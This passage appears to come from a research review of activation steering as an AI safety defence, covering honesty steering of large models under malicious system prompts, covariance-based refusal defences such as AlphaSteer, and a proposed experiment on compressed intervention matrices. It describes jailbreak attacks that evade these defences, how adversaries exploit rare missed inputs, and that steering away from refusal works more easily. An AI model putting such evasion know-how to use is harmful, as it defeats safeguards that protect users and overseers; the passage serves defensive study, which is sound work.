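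That study steers with vectors. For methods that use a covariance, it is probably safer to estimate the covariance on the quantised model that will serve users. The original model's activations are slightly different, and collecting more of them would not remove the difference.

There is even less evidence about low-rank compression of the weights. The CARE results were perplexity and accuracy scores, which could stay the same while refusals change.

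### Safety steering on larger models

The most detailed safety study on a large model is *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026), which steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty and compassion while a malicious system prompt instructed them to behave otherwise. Llama-3.3-70B has a width of 8,192, greater than Kimi K3's.

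Their method needs little data because it uses only one direction per layer. For honesty, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake and a user asked about it. They recorded the model's honest and dishonest answers and trained a logistic classifier to tell them apart by their average activations. The classifier's weights, rescaled to length one, give the direction v. Its decision boundary gives a threshold m for the component vᵀh.

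The simplest of their three interventions adds a multiple of v to every token. The other two act only on tokens whose component is below m. One moves the component to a target value s taken from the honest examples:

h′ = h + (s − vᵀh)v

The other reflects the activation across the boundary:

h′ = h + 2(m − vᵀh)v

(A strength setting can make the reflection partial or make it stronger.) Both are matrix-valued interventions in a narrow sense, because the change depends on h through the rank-one matrix vvᵀ. But neither uses a covariance matrix, and the program stores only the direction and one or two numbers per layer.

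On Llama, the best settings raised honesty to about 62–77 out of 100 and compassion to about 71–78. All three interventions kept the text reasonably coherent. Adding the vector to every token damaged general abilities the most and caused more repetition in long conversations. The reflection preserved abilities best. The honesty direction also reduced deception in a multi-agent game and restored honesty in a model with emergent misalignment, though the data used to train the direction included neither case.

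This is good evidence that a simple intervention can affect safety-relevant behaviour at a width of 8,192. It doesn't show what happens when someone compresses a large matrix, because the experiment didn't use one. The same is true of *Refusal Steering*, which used one regularised vector. Although Qwen3-Next-80B has 80 billion parameters, its width is only 2,048, so its activations are fairly small.

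The closest test of a covariance-based defence on a large model is still Canesse and colleagues' run of AlphaSteer on Llama-4-Scout. They tried only one version of the matrix, so they could not isolate the effect of estimation error.

There is also no simple rule for carrying settings from small models to large ones. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering vectors changed refusal less as the models grew. It suggests that the additional computation in later layers overwhelms the vector. Cao and colleagues found the opposite in the Qwen3.5 family, where steering produced more harmful answers in the 9-billion and 27-billion models than in the 4-billion one. The studies used different vectors and behaviours, so an operator would have to tune the strength again for each model.

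The Llama 2 study also found that pushing the model away from refusal worked much better than pushing it towards refusal. If that holds more widely, an error that shifts an intervention away from refusal could matter more than an equally large error in the other direction.

### Good averages can hide a missed input

A method can miss a dangerous input and still score well on three common measurements. Captured variance barely changes when a rare direction disappears. The mean refusal rate can be high even if one kind of attack always works. At a strength of 0.4, for example, AlphaSteer stopped every prompt from the AdvPrompter attack but none from one of the FlipAttack sets. Accuracy on benign prompts is measured without any harmful prompts.

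Suppose one harmful request in 1,000 belongs to a kind that the intervention never affects, and the model refuses 99% of the rest. The model still refuses 98.9% of harmful requests overall. A random test of 100 harmful requests has about a 90% chance of missing the rare kind. The approximate matrix could also capture 99.9% of the variance and leave benign accuracy unchanged, so the gap would not appear in any of the reported results.

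When failures are accidental, the harm is limited because such requests are rare. But an adversary who finds an input that the method misses can send it every time, so the refusal rate for that person is close to zero. Safety against adversaries therefore depends on the worst result among the inputs a determined person could find. Passing 100 random tests without a failure makes a failure rate above about 3% unlikely for requests from the same source, but it doesn't limit the failure rate for requests that someone has selected because they fail.

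An approximate matrix makes this harder to judge because its errors are not spread evenly over inputs. The exact and approximate versions may intervene almost identically on most prompts but very differently on a few. They can also have the same average refusal rate but miss different prompts. If each refuses 95% of a test set, they could disagree on up to 10% of it.

Tests in which an attacker adapts to the defence are more informative. In Sheng and colleagues' test, 4.5% of attempts against AlphaSteer succeeded, and a stronger search could find more failures.

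Low harm scores can also come from broken text. When Cao and colleagues raised the steering strength in another experiment, coherent harmful answers rose to 37.4% and then fell to zero. At the highest strength, only four of the 313 answers were coherent, so the drop came from incoherent output rather than a safer model.

The same problem may affect refusal rates. Sheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label each response as a refusal or a successful jailbreak, with no category for nonsense. In one example they print, adding the refusal vector to Llama on every prompt produced garbled text, yet they report a 100% defence rate for that method against the same type of attack. GPT-4o probably counted at least some broken answers as refusals.

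### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies compares refusals under an exact intervention matrix and a compressed one on the same frontier-size model. Sheng and colleagues varied the cutoff, but with exact eigenvectors and on an 8-billion-parameter model. Störk compared a full matrix with a sketch, but for continual learning and on a 160-million-parameter model. Herbster and colleagues used a model of the right width but did not use covariance.

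A direct test would use a model with a width of about 7,168 and estimate one benign second-moment matrix from several million activations. Researchers would build AlphaSteer's projector, or a conceptor, from the exact matrix and from several substitutes: sketches of different sizes, a low-rank matrix with and without a diagonal, and an exact matrix from a tenth of the data. Running every version at the same strength would isolate the effect of the approximation. Retuning each version would show whether the lost performance could be recovered, and whether recovering it weakened the defence.

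Researchers should test each version on the same prompts and count the requests that one version refuses and another answers. They should report the lowest defence rate for any attack family alongside the average, and score broken text separately. They should also let an attacker adapt to each version, because an attack tuned against the exact matrix might miss a weakness that only the sketch has.

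Running a frontier-size model on millions of tokens and then judging thousands of its answers would cost far more than the exact matrix.
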